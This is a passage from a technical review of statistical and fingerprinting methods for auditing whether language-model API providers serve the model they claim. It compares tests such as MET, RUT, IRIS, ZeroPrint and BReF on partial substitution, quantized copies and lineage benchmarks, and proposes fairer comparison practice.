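The one-day gap between runs didn't explain the disagreement either. In a follow-up with the same 100 requests, the median agreement was 80.5% between two runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Four providers, each serving a different model, had same-day medians between 74% and 88%. Some of them attach a label to each response to identify the system configuration, but these labels didn't help explain the disagreement. OpenAI's label took 19 values in one day, and two responses with the same label agreed no more often than two with different labels.

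Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server, with kernels designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Of the repeated rankings, 1.3% differed when the server was otherwise idle and 10.8% differed when it was handling eight other streams of requests. So even with these kernels, load can cause about as much disagreement as they saw on the commercial endpoints, though they couldn't establish that load was the cause there.

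An auditor can measure this kind of instability by testing the reference endpoint against itself several times, under different loads, before testing other providers. The auditor could use the results to set a tolerance margin, so that a provider fails only if it differs from the reference by more than the reference varied across its own tests.

### Perturbation fingerprints under the same changes

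A perturbation fingerprint might cope better with hidden prompts, as long as they shift the answers to the original and edited prompts equally.

*Reading Between the Lines* includes altered system prompts among the changes someone might make to hide a copied model, so ZeroPrint is meant to work despite them. The most direct evidence is still the AdaptPrint experiment, in which it was right less than half the time when its stored fingerprints came from a general system prompt. Parikh's one-word method did much better under a system prompt, with fewer requests and more candidates, but its prompts were far shorter and the models were different.

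There is less evidence for BReF, because Zeng and colleagues did not test a hidden prompt or a second server. They gave every model prompts built in the same way, and their robustness checks covered tokenization, answer order, the choice of edits and probability calibration. The effect of a system prompt that makes a model strongly prefer one answer letter might cancel out, but a system prompt with an instruction to explain itself before answering could change how the model responds to edits such as "Please answer carefully."

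Differences between servers pose another problem for both methods. A lasting difference may cancel like any other shared shift, but random variation doesn't. Both methods would be easy to test. The five small models and three system messages that Wang and colleagues used are enough to start, and running the same models on a second type of GPU would test the effect of changing the server.

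## How small or how partial a substitution can be detected

An auditor who tolerates legitimate differences between servers will also miss dishonest changes of the same size. A substitution can be hard to detect because the substitute closely resembles the claimed model or because the provider uses it for only some requests.

### Small changes to the weights

MET's power varies widely between models. This is how often it detected each change in the Wikipedia simulations by Gao and colleagues, with three models added to the original five:

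| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 75% |

MET usually detects 4-bit quantization, although it missed most cases in Gemma-2 9B. It always detects 8-bit copies of the two 70B models, but for other models its detection rate can be as low as just above its false-positive rate. It is weak at detecting 16-bit weights. An auditor who has the weights should make an 8-bit copy and run the test on it before treating a pass as evidence against 8-bit quantization.

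The choice of prompts can matter as much as the model. MET detected the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B in 11% of trials when the prompts were only in English, but in every trial when they were only in French or only in Spanish. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it suggests that an auditor should try several languages.

MET is quite sensitive to fine-tuning. It detected the change to Llama-3 8B more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples of either Wikipedia text or code. The test prompts all came from Wikipedia, so training on code had also changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

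Swaps to another maker's model are the easiest to detect. Gao and colleagues compared five reference models with 12 others each, and MET detected every swap outside the Llama family in every trial. Within the family, it distinguished Llama-3.1 70B from a Llama-3.1 8B reference 75% of the time. A dishonest seller would do the reverse and serve the 8B model as the 70B one, which MET detected only 53% of the time. The distance between the models is the same in both directions, but the test judges it against the variation in the reference's own answers. (The 53% has a reported standard error of zero, so it may come from a single set of prompts.)

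Gao and colleagues compared these models' outputs character by character because their tokenizers differ. This reduces the test's power, because a longer or shorter word shifts the text after it out of alignment. Unrelated English texts still have the same letter at about 7% of positions by chance, so the misaligned text adds noise but little information. For Llama-3 8B, comparing characters instead of tokens lowered MET's power from 79% to 30% against the 8-bit copy and from 100% to 62% against the watermarked copy. Collecting 50 completions per prompt instead of ten raised the character-level power to 96% and 100%.

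Zhu and colleagues also tested RUT on quantized models, with 100 requests per audit. They scored it by the area under the power curve, as they had for jailbreaks. A test that flags 5% of endpoints regardless of which model they run has an area of 0.05.

| Quantized model | RUT | MMD test from MET | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
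| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

No test reliably detected the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, and RUT did no better on them than a test that ignores the answers. RUT's advantage on the 4-bit copies varies by model and is very small for Llama. On programming and mathematics prompts, RUT had the larger area in six of the eight comparisons where detection was feasible, although the paper's text reports seven.

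The Kolmogorov–Smirnov column gives results for a test that measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of pooled log-rank scores. The test is too conservative here because both samples come from the same prompts and so differ less by chance than it assumes. When the same model ran on two kinds of GPU, the test flagged a difference in at most 0.4% of trials, well below the intended 5%. Its unnecessarily high threshold reduces its power, so this baseline understates what pooled scores can detect.

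BReF should still recognise a model after a small change, but it has difficulty with close relatives. Zeng and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.967 between a model and its direct parent, and 0.787 between a model and other members of its family. BReF separated parents from models of other families perfectly, but its AUC for separating parents from 43 same-family pairs was 0.897. A randomly chosen parent therefore scores below a randomly chosen relative about one time in ten.

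BReF could still rank all 22 parents first because a ranking compares only one suspect's candidates, while the AUC also compares scores across suspects. For example, one model might score 0.98 with its parent and 0.95 with a sibling, while another scores 0.93 with its parent and 0.80 with a sibling. Both rankings put the parent first, but no single threshold accepts both parents and rejects both siblings. An auditor with only one candidate parent needs such a threshold.

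### When only some requests go to another model

Suppose a provider sends a randomly chosen fraction e of requests to a substitute. If the claimed model gives an answer with probability p and the substitute gives it with probability r, users see it with probability (1 − e)p + er. The difference from the claimed model is:

$$(1-e)p+er-p=e(r-p)$$

The one-hot and Hamming versions of MMD add up squares of such differences, over whole answers or over the tokens at each position. Every term therefore shrinks by a factor of e²:

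$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q_e)=e^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R)$$

Here P is the claimed model's distribution, R is the substitute's and Q_e is the mixture. Expanding the three averages in the general MMD formula gives the same result for any kernel. Substituting on 30% of requests gives 9% of the signal from substituting on all of them, and substituting on 10% gives 1%.

The noise in an estimated MMD is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples. To keep the same signal-to-noise ratio, the auditor needs about 1/e² times as many answers from each model, or about 11 times as many for a 30% substitution and 100 times as many for a 10% substitution. RUT has the same problem because partial substitution multiplies the departure from uniform percentiles by e, and the test squares that departure.

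Wang and colleagues mixed answers from two pairs of OpenAI models and ran AgentProv's MMD test on the tool choices. Their measurements can be used to check the predictions below. Chance differences and self-matches keep the measured distance above zero even with no substitution. Each prediction is this noise floor plus e² times the difference between the distance at full substitution and the floor. Distances are in units of 10⁻⁵.

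| Share substituted | GPT-4o-mini served as GPT-4o | Predicted | GPT-5.4-mini served as GPT-5.4 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75, pass | | 0.35, pass | |
| 30% | 1.2, pass | 1.3 | 0.84, pass | 0.86 |
| 50% | 2.5, pass | 2.2 | 2.0, pass | 1.8 |
| 60% | 2.9, fail | 2.9 | 2.4, pass | 2.4 |
| 70% | 3.6, fail | 3.7 | 3.1, fail | 3.1 |
| 80% | 4.5, fail | 4.6 | 4.1, fail | 4.0 |
| 100% | 6.7, fail | | 6.0, fail | |

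The fit is close. Both mixtures passed at 50%, so the test can miss substitution at that level. Each entry gives only one decision, so the exact level at which the test begins to reject is uncertain.

The AgentProv results show that an MMD test can detect partial substitution when the substituted share is large enough, at least with tool choices. Zhu and colleagues show the same for text. If the MMD test detected only complete substitution, its area for 4-bit Llama would be about 0.05, but it was 0.625. Zhang, Zhang and Qin, however, state that MET can't audit partial substitution.

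The statement is fairer if it means that MET doesn't estimate the share or name the substitute. But if the auditor knows the substitute, the e² rule gives an estimate of the share. The auditor subtracts the noise floor from the measured distance, divides by the distance at full substitution and takes the square root. For the two 30% mixtures in the table, this gives estimates of 28% and 29%.

### Rare answers that reveal a substitute

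IRIS is meant to avoid needing on the order of 1/e² samples by looking for individual replies that the claimed model would almost never give. It scores each random string by how unlikely the claimed model is to produce it, and counts the string as a "tell" if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the claimed model never produces tells and the substitute produces them at rate q. One tell is then enough to expose the substitution. To see at least one with probability 1 − δ, the auditor needs about this many requests:

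$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{e\,q}$$

If half of the substitute's replies contain a tell, a 95% chance of detection takes about 60 requests when it serves 10% of traffic and about 120 when it serves 5%, so halving the share only doubles the number of requests needed.

If the claimed model also produces tells, at rate a, the auditor has to notice that there are too many. The expected excess is me(q − a), while the count varies by chance by about the square root of ma(1 − a). For small shares, the required number of requests is then proportional to:

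$$\frac{a(1-a)}{e^2(q-a)^2}$$

At a 5% false-positive rate, detecting the same substitute takes about 350 requests if it answers 10% of them and about 1,200 if it answers 5%.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin mixed replies from 17 commercial and open models and found that the number of requests needed to detect a substitution grew roughly as 1/e, where e is the share of replies that were substituted. The median was about 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests for shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. These counts come only from pairs of models that IRIS can separate well. They are the number of requests at which the AUC between honest and mixed batches reaches 0.95, which doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate. In a separate experiment with a fixed false-positive rate, the number of requests still grew at close to 1/e when small Qwen3 models replaced an 8B one.

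Detecting a substitution from a few tells requires a large reference sample, because the auditor has to know that the claimed model almost never produces them. Suppose the auditor collects 50 replies from each model and finds five tells from the suspect and none from the reference. Randomly splitting the 100 replies into two equal groups would put all five tells in the same group 5.6% of the time, so the result isn't quite significant at the 5% level. If the reference had produced no tells in 3,000 replies, one tell in the suspect's 50 replies would be significant (p = 0.016), as long as the auditor had defined a tell beforehand.

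To keep false alarms below 5% in an audit of m requests, the claimed model's tell rate should be below 0.05/m. If no reference reply contains a tell, 1,000 replies can support this guarantee for 16 requests, 3,000 for 50 and 10,000 for 166. A 64-request audit would need about 3,800 tell-free replies. An auditor with the weights can generate these cheaply, and one who pays for each reply can reuse them.

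The test that Zhang, Zhang and Qin used for their main results allows for a fixed rate of tells from the claimed model, so it needs the larger number of requests, on the order of 1/e². With 80 requests, its average power was 30% when 10% of requests went to the substitute, 67% when 20% did and 85% when 30% did. The false-positive rate averaged 1.7% but reached 56% for one pair. A more careful version of the test lowered the worst false-positive rate to 39%, but it also lowered the average power at a 30% share to 78%.

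These averages cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of claimed model and substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin left out the other 54 because too few of the substitute's replies would count as tells. Many of the excluded pairs are closely related models, such as Qwen3 models of different sizes, and a provider trying to save money might well choose a smaller model from the same family. The test reached 95% power at a 30% share for only about half of all 272 pairs.

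IRIS can also estimate the share. If f is the observed rate of tells, then:

$$\hat e=\frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

For example, if a is 5%, q is 65% and the auditor sees tells in 23% of replies, the estimated share is 30%. If the substitute is unknown, so is q, but q can't exceed 100%, so the share must be at least 19% if the other two rates are accurate. In the experiments, the estimates were usually within about four percentage points when IRIS had a profile of the substitute. Removing that profile lowered power at a 30% share only from 85% to 78%.

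These results assume that the provider chooses independently which requests to substitute. A provider that switches models when demand is high might substitute in long runs. In simulations with 30% of requests substituted, IRIS's power fell from 100% when substitutions were independent to 77% when runs averaged about 16 requests. Spreading an audit over several days would help, but if a provider can recognise audit requests and answer them with the genuine model, the auditor may see no substitutions at all.

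### The case for trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users can reliably catch a provider determined to hide a substitution. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, but accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, and guessing would give 50%. Standard test scores were also little help, since Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Comparing greedy answers would flag every commercial endpoint tested, because across 100 prompts their answers never exactly matched those from a local copy.

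They also ran MET on mixtures of answers from 70B Llama models and their 8-bit copies. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, power fell to about 5%, no better than the false-positive rate. The e² rule predicts a large drop, since only 4% of the signal remains. An auditor could compensate by collecting about 25 times as many answers, which at the prices Gao and colleagues paid would raise the cost of the Wikipedia test on the most expensive endpoint from $0.14 to about $3.50. The low power therefore reflects the small sample more than a limit of the method.

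Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The hardware records a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) of the software and model weights it loads, then signs the record with a key that users can trace to the manufacturer. If the signed hash matches that of the published weights, and the user's encrypted connection ends inside the protected area, the user has strong evidence of which model answered. This works for a single request, so it doesn't depend on the share of requests for which the provider substitutes another model.

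The slowdown seems acceptable. On one Nvidia H100 GPU running Llama-3 8B, protection lowered total output by 15% with one request at a time but by only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works. The delay before the first token rose by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. Users would still have to trust the manufacturer, and providers would have to install suitable hardware and let outsiders check the software they run.

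Zhang, Zhang and Qin reply that such schemes depend on the provider's cooperation, while a customer can run a statistical audit without it. TOPLOC, which they cite, also needs that cooperation, because the provider must publish compact codes computed from the model's internal activity for others to check. A dishonest provider has little reason to offer either, although customers could treat a refusal as a warning sign.

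Wang and colleagues point out that the provider in their experiment had to use the genuine model for about half of the requests to pass AgentProv, which gives up about half of the savings from substitution. Testing with more requests would lower the share of substituted requests that can pass, and repeated checks can build up evidence. In simulations where 30% of requests were substituted, a sequential version of IRIS detected over 99% of substitutions for two of the three alternatives, after an average of about 28 requests for one and 68 for the other. It almost never detected the third, which was the same model at a slightly different temperature.

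The case for trusted hardware is strongest when a substitution is both small and partial. With 100 requests, RUT and MET's MMD test could hardly detect an 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B even when it answered every request. If the provider used that copy for only a tenth of requests, the MMD would shrink by a factor of 100, and an affordable statistical audit would have little chance of detecting the substitution.

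## What happened when these methods were run on the same benchmark

MET, RUT and AgentProv each separated all 630 of AgentProv's pairs, so those pairs can't be used to rank the equality tests. Three harder comparisons produce conflicting rankings. ZeroPrint scores above MET on one benchmark but finds half as many parent models as MET on another. On a third, MET goes from far worse than guessing to almost perfect when the auditor collects eight answers instead of one.

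### LeafBench

Shao and colleagues built LeafBench to test whether a fingerprint recognises models made from a given source. It starts from seven open models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights: two sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and TinyLlama. Of its 149 instances, 65 are separate sets of weights. These are the original models and models derived from them by instruction training, fine-tuning, quantization, merging or distillation. The other 84 are the seven instruction-trained models, each run in 12 settings, such as with a system prompt, a different temperature or added documents.

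The benchmark uses thirteen models as sources, six pretrained and seven instruction-trained. It pairs each source with all 149 instances, including the source itself, which gives 1,937 pairs.

The paper defines a pair as related if the suspect is a known derivative of the source. The results suggest that it used a looser rule, under which all models from the same starting model count as related. HuRef, which compares weights, separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly for six of the seven instruction-trained sources. It could hardly have done so if the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B counted as unrelated to its instruction-trained version, because their weights are so similar. Under the looser rule, 279 pairs are related and 1,658 are not.

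| Method | What it reads from the suspect | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Hidden states | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | Gradients of the weights | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MET | Text | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.632 | 25.3% |
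| SEF | Text | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The scores for PDF, HuRef and Gradient come from Shao and colleagues, and the rest come from *Reading Between the Lines*, the ZeroPrint paper. SEF is a simple baseline that compares the average embeddings of two models' answers.

REEF needs the hidden states of both models. The auditor runs the models on the same 200 statements and records one hidden state per statement. The hidden states of different models may have different lengths, so REEF compares them only within each model. It calculates how similar each statement's hidden state is to every other statement's, which gives a 200 × 200 table per model, and then measures how well the two tables agree:

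$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

Here K and L are the two tables after centring, and the score (centered kernel alignment) is 1 if they are proportional.

In TRAP, the owner uses the source model's weights to optimise a string of text added to a prompt until the model answers with a number the owner picked in advance. An unrelated model is unlikely to give that number, so the auditor needs only text from the suspect model. However, nobody can use TRAP without the source model's weights.

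On this benchmark, an auditor can recognise almost every related model with access to the weights, but not from text alone. At a 1% false-positive rate, or about 17 wrong matches among the 1,658 unrelated pairs, ZeroPrint misses nearly two thirds of the related pairs. Accuracy makes the text methods look better than they are. LLMmap reaches 84.4% and TRAP 82.0%, but calling every pair unrelated would be right at least 85.6% of the time.

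The ranking of the text methods also depends on the measure. TRAP is second by AUC but last by the share of related pairs found at a 1% false positive rate. ZeroPrint's AUC is 0.008 higher than TRAP's, which is less than the standard deviation of either score.

ZeroPrint's lead over MET is clearer in AUC than at low false-positive rates. *Reading Between the Lines* reports the same AUCs as the LeafBench paper for the other baselines, but a new one for MET. In the LeafBench paper, MET's AUC was slightly lower, at 0.654, but MET found 35.6% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, only one percentage point fewer than ZeroPrint.

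The new score comes from running MET eight times with 25 samples each, to match ZeroPrint's 200 responses. The original simulations used 250, so this version had a fifth less data. It's also unclear whether the eight runs were pooled. If each run had one completion per prompt and was analysed separately, MET could not have measured how much a model's own answers vary.

Other researchers have checked only some of these results. *SELF* (2025), which proposes another weight-based fingerprint, tested REEF on LeafBench's 65 sets of weights and got an AUC of 0.878, with 62.7% of related pairs found at 1% false positives, both close to the original figures. *SELF* also notes that none of the three methods it compared recognised one merged model, dot-v2.7, as a relative of TinyLlama, and suggests that too little of TinyLlama went into the merge. A few of the pairs that the benchmark labels "related"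 may therefore not be meaningfully related.

### MET mostly finds identical weights

Shao and colleagues found that text methods do much worse when the source is a pretrained model. MET's AUC averages 0.54 for pretrained sources and 0.78 for instruction-trained ones. The researchers suggest that pretrained models give more random answers, which weakens their fingerprints.

The make-up of the benchmark is another possible explanation. All 84 changes of setting use instruction-trained models, so when the source is instruction-trained, about 61% of the related pairs consist of two models with identical weights. For a pretrained source the figure is under 5%, because only the source itself has the same weights.

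Suppose MET ranks every pair with identical weights above all the unrelated pairs, and ranks the other related pairs at random. If a share s of the related pairs have identical weights, then:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=s+\frac{1-s}{2}=\frac{1+s}{2}$$

This crude assumption predicts MET's scores in the LeafBench paper quite well:

| Pairs | Share with identical weights | Predicted AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
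| All | 35% | 0.67 | 0.654 |
| Instruction-trained source | 61% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Pretrained source | 5% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Suspect is an original pretrained model | 50% | 0.75 | 0.770 |
| Suspect is an original instruction-trained model | 54% | 0.77 | 0.725 |
| Suspect is fine-tuned | 0% | 0.50 | 0.505 |

The share of related pairs that MET found at 1% false positives, 35.6%, also nearly equals the share with identical weights. On LeafBench, then, MET behaves like the equality test it is. It recognises a model under a new system prompt or temperature more often than not, and is no better than guessing on fine-tuned copies. (The calculation assumes the looser definition of "related".)

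TRAP and LLMmap show a similar gap between the two kinds of source. The average AUCs are 0.84 and 0.59 for TRAP, and 0.74 and 0.51 for LLMmap. REEF, which uses hidden states, does about equally well on both kinds. These results don't rule out the explanation by Shao and colleagues, since pretrained models may also be harder to fingerprint.

### Finding the parent among 19 candidates

The benchmark that Zeng and colleagues built for BReF is harder because the suspect's siblings and grandparents count as wrong answers. Pairing each of the 22 suspects with each of the 19 candidate parents, except where both are the same model, gives 411 pairs.

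| Method | Parent ranked first | Parent in the top three | AUC against other families | AUC against all non-parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BReF | 22 | 22 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| REEF | 15 | 21 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| Answer agreement | 14 | 16 | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| MET | 14 | 15 | 0.779 | 0.775 |
| ZeroPrint | 7 | 9 | 0.714 | 0.693 |
| LLMmap | 5 | 11 | 0.703 | 0.694 |

Zeng and colleagues ran every baseline themselves, with these settings:

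- For MET, they sampled completions as Gao and colleagues had in the Wikipedia simulations, and compared them character by character. They ranked candidates by the raw MMD, smallest first, and ignored the p-value.
- For ZeroPrint, they used the official code and its usual 200 responses. Pretrained models received plain prompts, and instruction-trained models received them inside a chat template where one was available.
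- For LLMmap, they sent the eight standard queries, decoded greedily, and measured the cosine distance between fingerprints from the released encoder.
- For REEF, they took hidden states from one fixed layer for the first 200 statements in TruthfulQA. As a check, they reproduced a known score for one pair of Qwen models exactly.

Answer agreement, their own baseline, counts how often two models prefer the same letter on BReF's 971 multiple-choice questions, each under the 13 edits, for a total of 12,623 decisions per pair of models. A model and its parent agreed on 65% of these decisions on average, and models from different families on 41%.

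This simple count found as many parents as MET and twice as many as ZeroPrint. It keeps only each model's preferred letter, not the probabilities, and doesn't measure how a model's output changes after an edit, so shared answers alone are a useful sign of descent. But it used thousands of questions, while ZeroPrint used ten prompts. It also needed the model's probabilities to identify the preferred letter. An auditor who sees only text could try greedy decoding instead, provided the model answers with a single letter.

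BReF's lead over each of the other five is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.023 or less). Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether MET is better than ZeroPrint. Whether the difference is significant depends on how many parents both methods found. If MET found all seven of ZeroPrint's parents and seven more, the p-value would be 0.016. If the two methods found none of the same parents, it would be 0.19.

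The ranking reversed because MET did better on the new benchmark. Its AUC against other families was 0.779, up from 0.661 on LeafBench. ZeroPrint's was 0.714, almost the same as its 0.720 on LeafBench.

### Six sizes of Qwen3

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They asked each model for strings of 16 random bits and tried to separate batches of replies by the claimed model from batches in which a model of another size had replaced it. The AUC here measures how well a method separates the two kinds of batch, averaged over 30 combinations of claimed model and substitute.

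| Method | AUC with one answer | AUC with eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | about 0.99 | about 1.00 |
| FLIPS | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| MET | 0.111 | 0.993 |
| RUT | 0.634 | 0.726 |

The AUC of 0.111 doesn't measure how well MET works as Gao and colleagues designed it, because the unbiased estimate of the MMD needs at least two answers from each model. With one, its divisor N(N − 1) is zero, so the estimate is undefined and the software has to substitute some value or formula. Zhang, Zhang and Qin call MET "degenerate at a single draw" but don't explain how they got a number. The ranking still contains signal, since reversing it would give an AUC of 0.889.

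With eight answers, MET is nearly perfect, and its gap to IRIS is below 0.01. The reported p-value for that gap, 2 × 10⁻³¹, is hard to accept. The reported method is a signed-rank test on 40 random splits of the data, and 40 paired values can't give a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻¹². The calculation probably treated the 30 model pairs within each split as independent observations, although they all reuse the same 120 replies per model.

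All the methods in this table used IRIS's prompt. MET normally spreads its samples over 25 prompts and RUT over 100, so the table compares their statistics on random strings, not the complete methods. The choice of prompt may be why RUT falls so far behind MET here, although Zhu and colleagues found RUT ahead on hidden jailbreaks. In a string of random bits, "0" and "1" are probably the two most likely tokens at nearly every step. RUT's score would then only count how often the model chose the less likely one and ignore the patterns in the string.

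### Why the rankings conflict

Part of the conflict arises because the two tests define a match differently. In the Qwen3 test, only the same model counts, which suits an equality test. On LeafBench, a fine-tuned copy also counts, and the breakdown by type of suspect shows that MET fails on exactly those copies. This difference in definition is the best-supported explanation for MET's low score on LeafBench.

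It can't explain why MET found the parents of 14 of the 22 suspects that Zeng and colleagues tested. Only six of the 22 are quantized copies, and the other 16 had further training. MET must have found the parents of at least eight of those 16, so its distances carry some information about descent.

The two teams may have used MET's output differently. Zeng and colleagues ranked by raw MMD. The LeafBench paper lists MMD as MET's measure but doesn't specify whether the score was the distance or the test's p-value. If it was the p-value, nearly all pairs of different models would tie at or near zero, and MET would do no better than chance on fine-tuned copies, as it did in the benchmark. This is a conjecture, but someone could check it in the benchmark's public code.

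Raw MMD can also misrank models because it depends partly on how varied each model's answers are. Suppose a fine-tuned model always answers "a". Its parent answers "a" 20% of the time and "b" 80% of the time, while an unrelated model spreads its answers evenly over 100 other words. With the one-hot kernel, the fine-tuned model's MMD is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 to its parent and 1 + 100 × 0.01² = 1.01 to the unrelated model, so the unrelated model ranks as closer even though it never answers "a". Correcting for this variety, as cosine similarity does, would rank the parent first. Nobody has reported trying this, so MET's 14 may understate how much can be learned from its samples.

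Chat templates could explain why ZeroPrint found the parent in only seven of the 22 cases. In 13 cases the parent is a pretrained model and the suspect is a chat or instruction-trained model, so the two probably received the same prompt in different formats. *Stemma* found that a similar mismatch could ruin a fingerprint. The formats match in the other nine cases, but Zeng and colleagues don't list which parents ZeroPrint found, so we can't tell whether its seven are among them. They also don't mention a chat template for MET, so we can't tell whether MET avoided the problem.

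The choice of prompts and the number of responses can affect scores enough to change how the methods rank. ZeroPrint leads MET by only 0.059 AUC on LeafBench, where changing the source of its prompts moved its AUC by up to 0.098 and tripling its responses raised it by 0.058. SEF's poor score is hard to interpret for the same reason. Unlike ZeroPrint, SEF doesn't subtract one answer from another, but it also used different prompts, mostly questions instead of code, and either difference might explain the gap.

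In each of the three comparisons, a team's new method came first or tied for first in tests the team ran itself. Four people worked on both LeafBench and ZeroPrint. Still, there is little sign that anyone ran a rival's method carelessly. Han and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, reproduced ZeroPrint's AUC on LeafBench almost exactly. Shao and colleagues reported almost the same AUC for MET in a paper where their only new method, SEF, came last.

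ZeroPrint and BReF more likely had a subtler advantage in their settings. ZeroPrint's source of prompts and BReF's number of questions were among the best that their own teams tried on these benchmarks, while the rival methods mostly ran with default settings chosen for other tasks.

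## How to compare the methods fairly

A fair comparison fixes the question, the level of access to the models and the budget before anyone sees the scores. It also needs thresholds that allow for benign differences between endpoints serving the same model, and enough unrelated models to show that one method's lead isn't due to chance.

### One question at a time

A fine-tuned copy of Llama should fail an equality test and pass a derivation test, so a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of test penalises some methods for correct answers. Equality tests should be compared on power at a stated false-positive rate, identification methods on accuracy when some endpoints run models that aren't in the database, and derivation methods on how many descendants they find at a fixed rate of false matches.

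A team can use a method for something other than its original purpose, as long as it says so. Zeng and colleagues did this properly when they ranked candidate parents by MET's raw distance, because they also listed each method's original purpose. But the MET test's control of false positives doesn't apply to a ranking by distance, so a poor ranking isn't evidence against the test.

### Access and cost

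More access should give better results, so a method that reads probabilities needs a rival that reads them too. This is what the methods need, with the amount of data they used in published experiments:

| Method | From the suspect | From the reference | Data from each suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MET | Text | Text | 250 answers of up to 50 tokens |
| RUT | Text | Text and token probabilities | 100 answers of up to 30 tokens |
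| AgentProv | Tool calls | Tool calls | 1,000 requests |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens | The same | A few one-token answers |
| LLMmap | Text | Stored signatures, made from text | 8 answers of up to 256 tokens |
| One-word answers | Text | Stored answers | About 40 one-word answers |
| ZeroPrint | Text | Text | 200 answers of up to 512 tokens |
| TRAP | Text | Weights | Up to 200 answers |
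| BReF | Probabilities of four answer letters | The same | 13,594 prompts |
| REEF | Hidden states | Hidden states | 200 statements |

At these limits, MET generates up to 12,500 tokens per model, ZeroPrint 102,400 and LLMmap 2,048. Zeng and colleagues ran all three with these limits and state that the budgets aren't equal. BReF generates almost no text, but at 100 tokens per prompt it would need about 1.4 million input tokens.

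*Reading Between the Lines* gave every method at most 200 requests. This is a reasonable start, but it lets ZeroPrint collect about ten times as much text as MET if each keeps its usual answer length. Run time is a poor substitute for counting tokens because it evidently depends on the software as well. ZeroPrint processed four models in 425 seconds, less time than MET took, although MET's answers are normally much shorter. A comparison should therefore report requests, input tokens and output tokens, with separate counts for the reference data, because an auditor can reuse it.

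A single budget can also happen to favour one method, so each method needs a curve of performance against budget. How a method divides its budget also affects its performance. Wang and colleagues found that AgentProv separated 68.6% of model pairs with 300 requests spread over 60 templates, 95.2% with 300 over 30, and 98.9% with only 250 over ten. Each point on the curve should use the best split the team can find using models that aren't in the final test.

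### How much difference to tolerate

With enough data, an equality test will reject because of differences that nobody cares about. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". The model said yes 87.0% of the time to one question and 94.8% to the other. About 210 answers to each question would be enough to detect this difference four times in five. They collected 168,700, and the p-value was practically zero. (According to the figure caption, one question also ended in "a great man" instead of "great", so the dots may not be the whole cause.)

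Acharyya and colleagues solve this problem by comparing the new question with a set of harmless rewordings of the old one. Their test finds the rewording with the most similar share of yes answers and rejects only if the gap exceeds a threshold. An auditor could do the same with honest deployments of a model in place of rewordings, but each extra deployment gives a dishonest endpoint another chance to match by luck, which lowers the test's power. Their analysis covers only yes-or-no answers.

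A tolerance margin is a more general solution. The auditor picks a distance θ that is small enough to ignore, and tests whether the true distance is larger:

$$H_0:\ \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\le\theta\qquad H_1:\ \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)>\theta$$

Suppose the margin θ is 0.010 and the estimated distance has a standard error of 0.002. An endpoint with an estimated distance of 0.014 is two standard errors above the margin, so the test flags it (p = 0.023). The test doesn't flag an endpoint at 0.011, even though that distance is clearly above zero.

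A pass doesn't show that the endpoint is within the margin. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) tests for this by reversing the hypotheses. It assumes that the distance is at least θ and rejects that assumption if the estimate is low enough. In the example, an endpoint with an estimated distance of 0.006 would count as close enough. If the estimate is between about 0.0067 and 0.0133, neither test is conclusive, and the auditor should collect more data or report that the result is unclear.

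The usual permutation test can't produce these p-values, because shuffling the labels simulates a distance of zero. The auditor needs a standard error or a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data.

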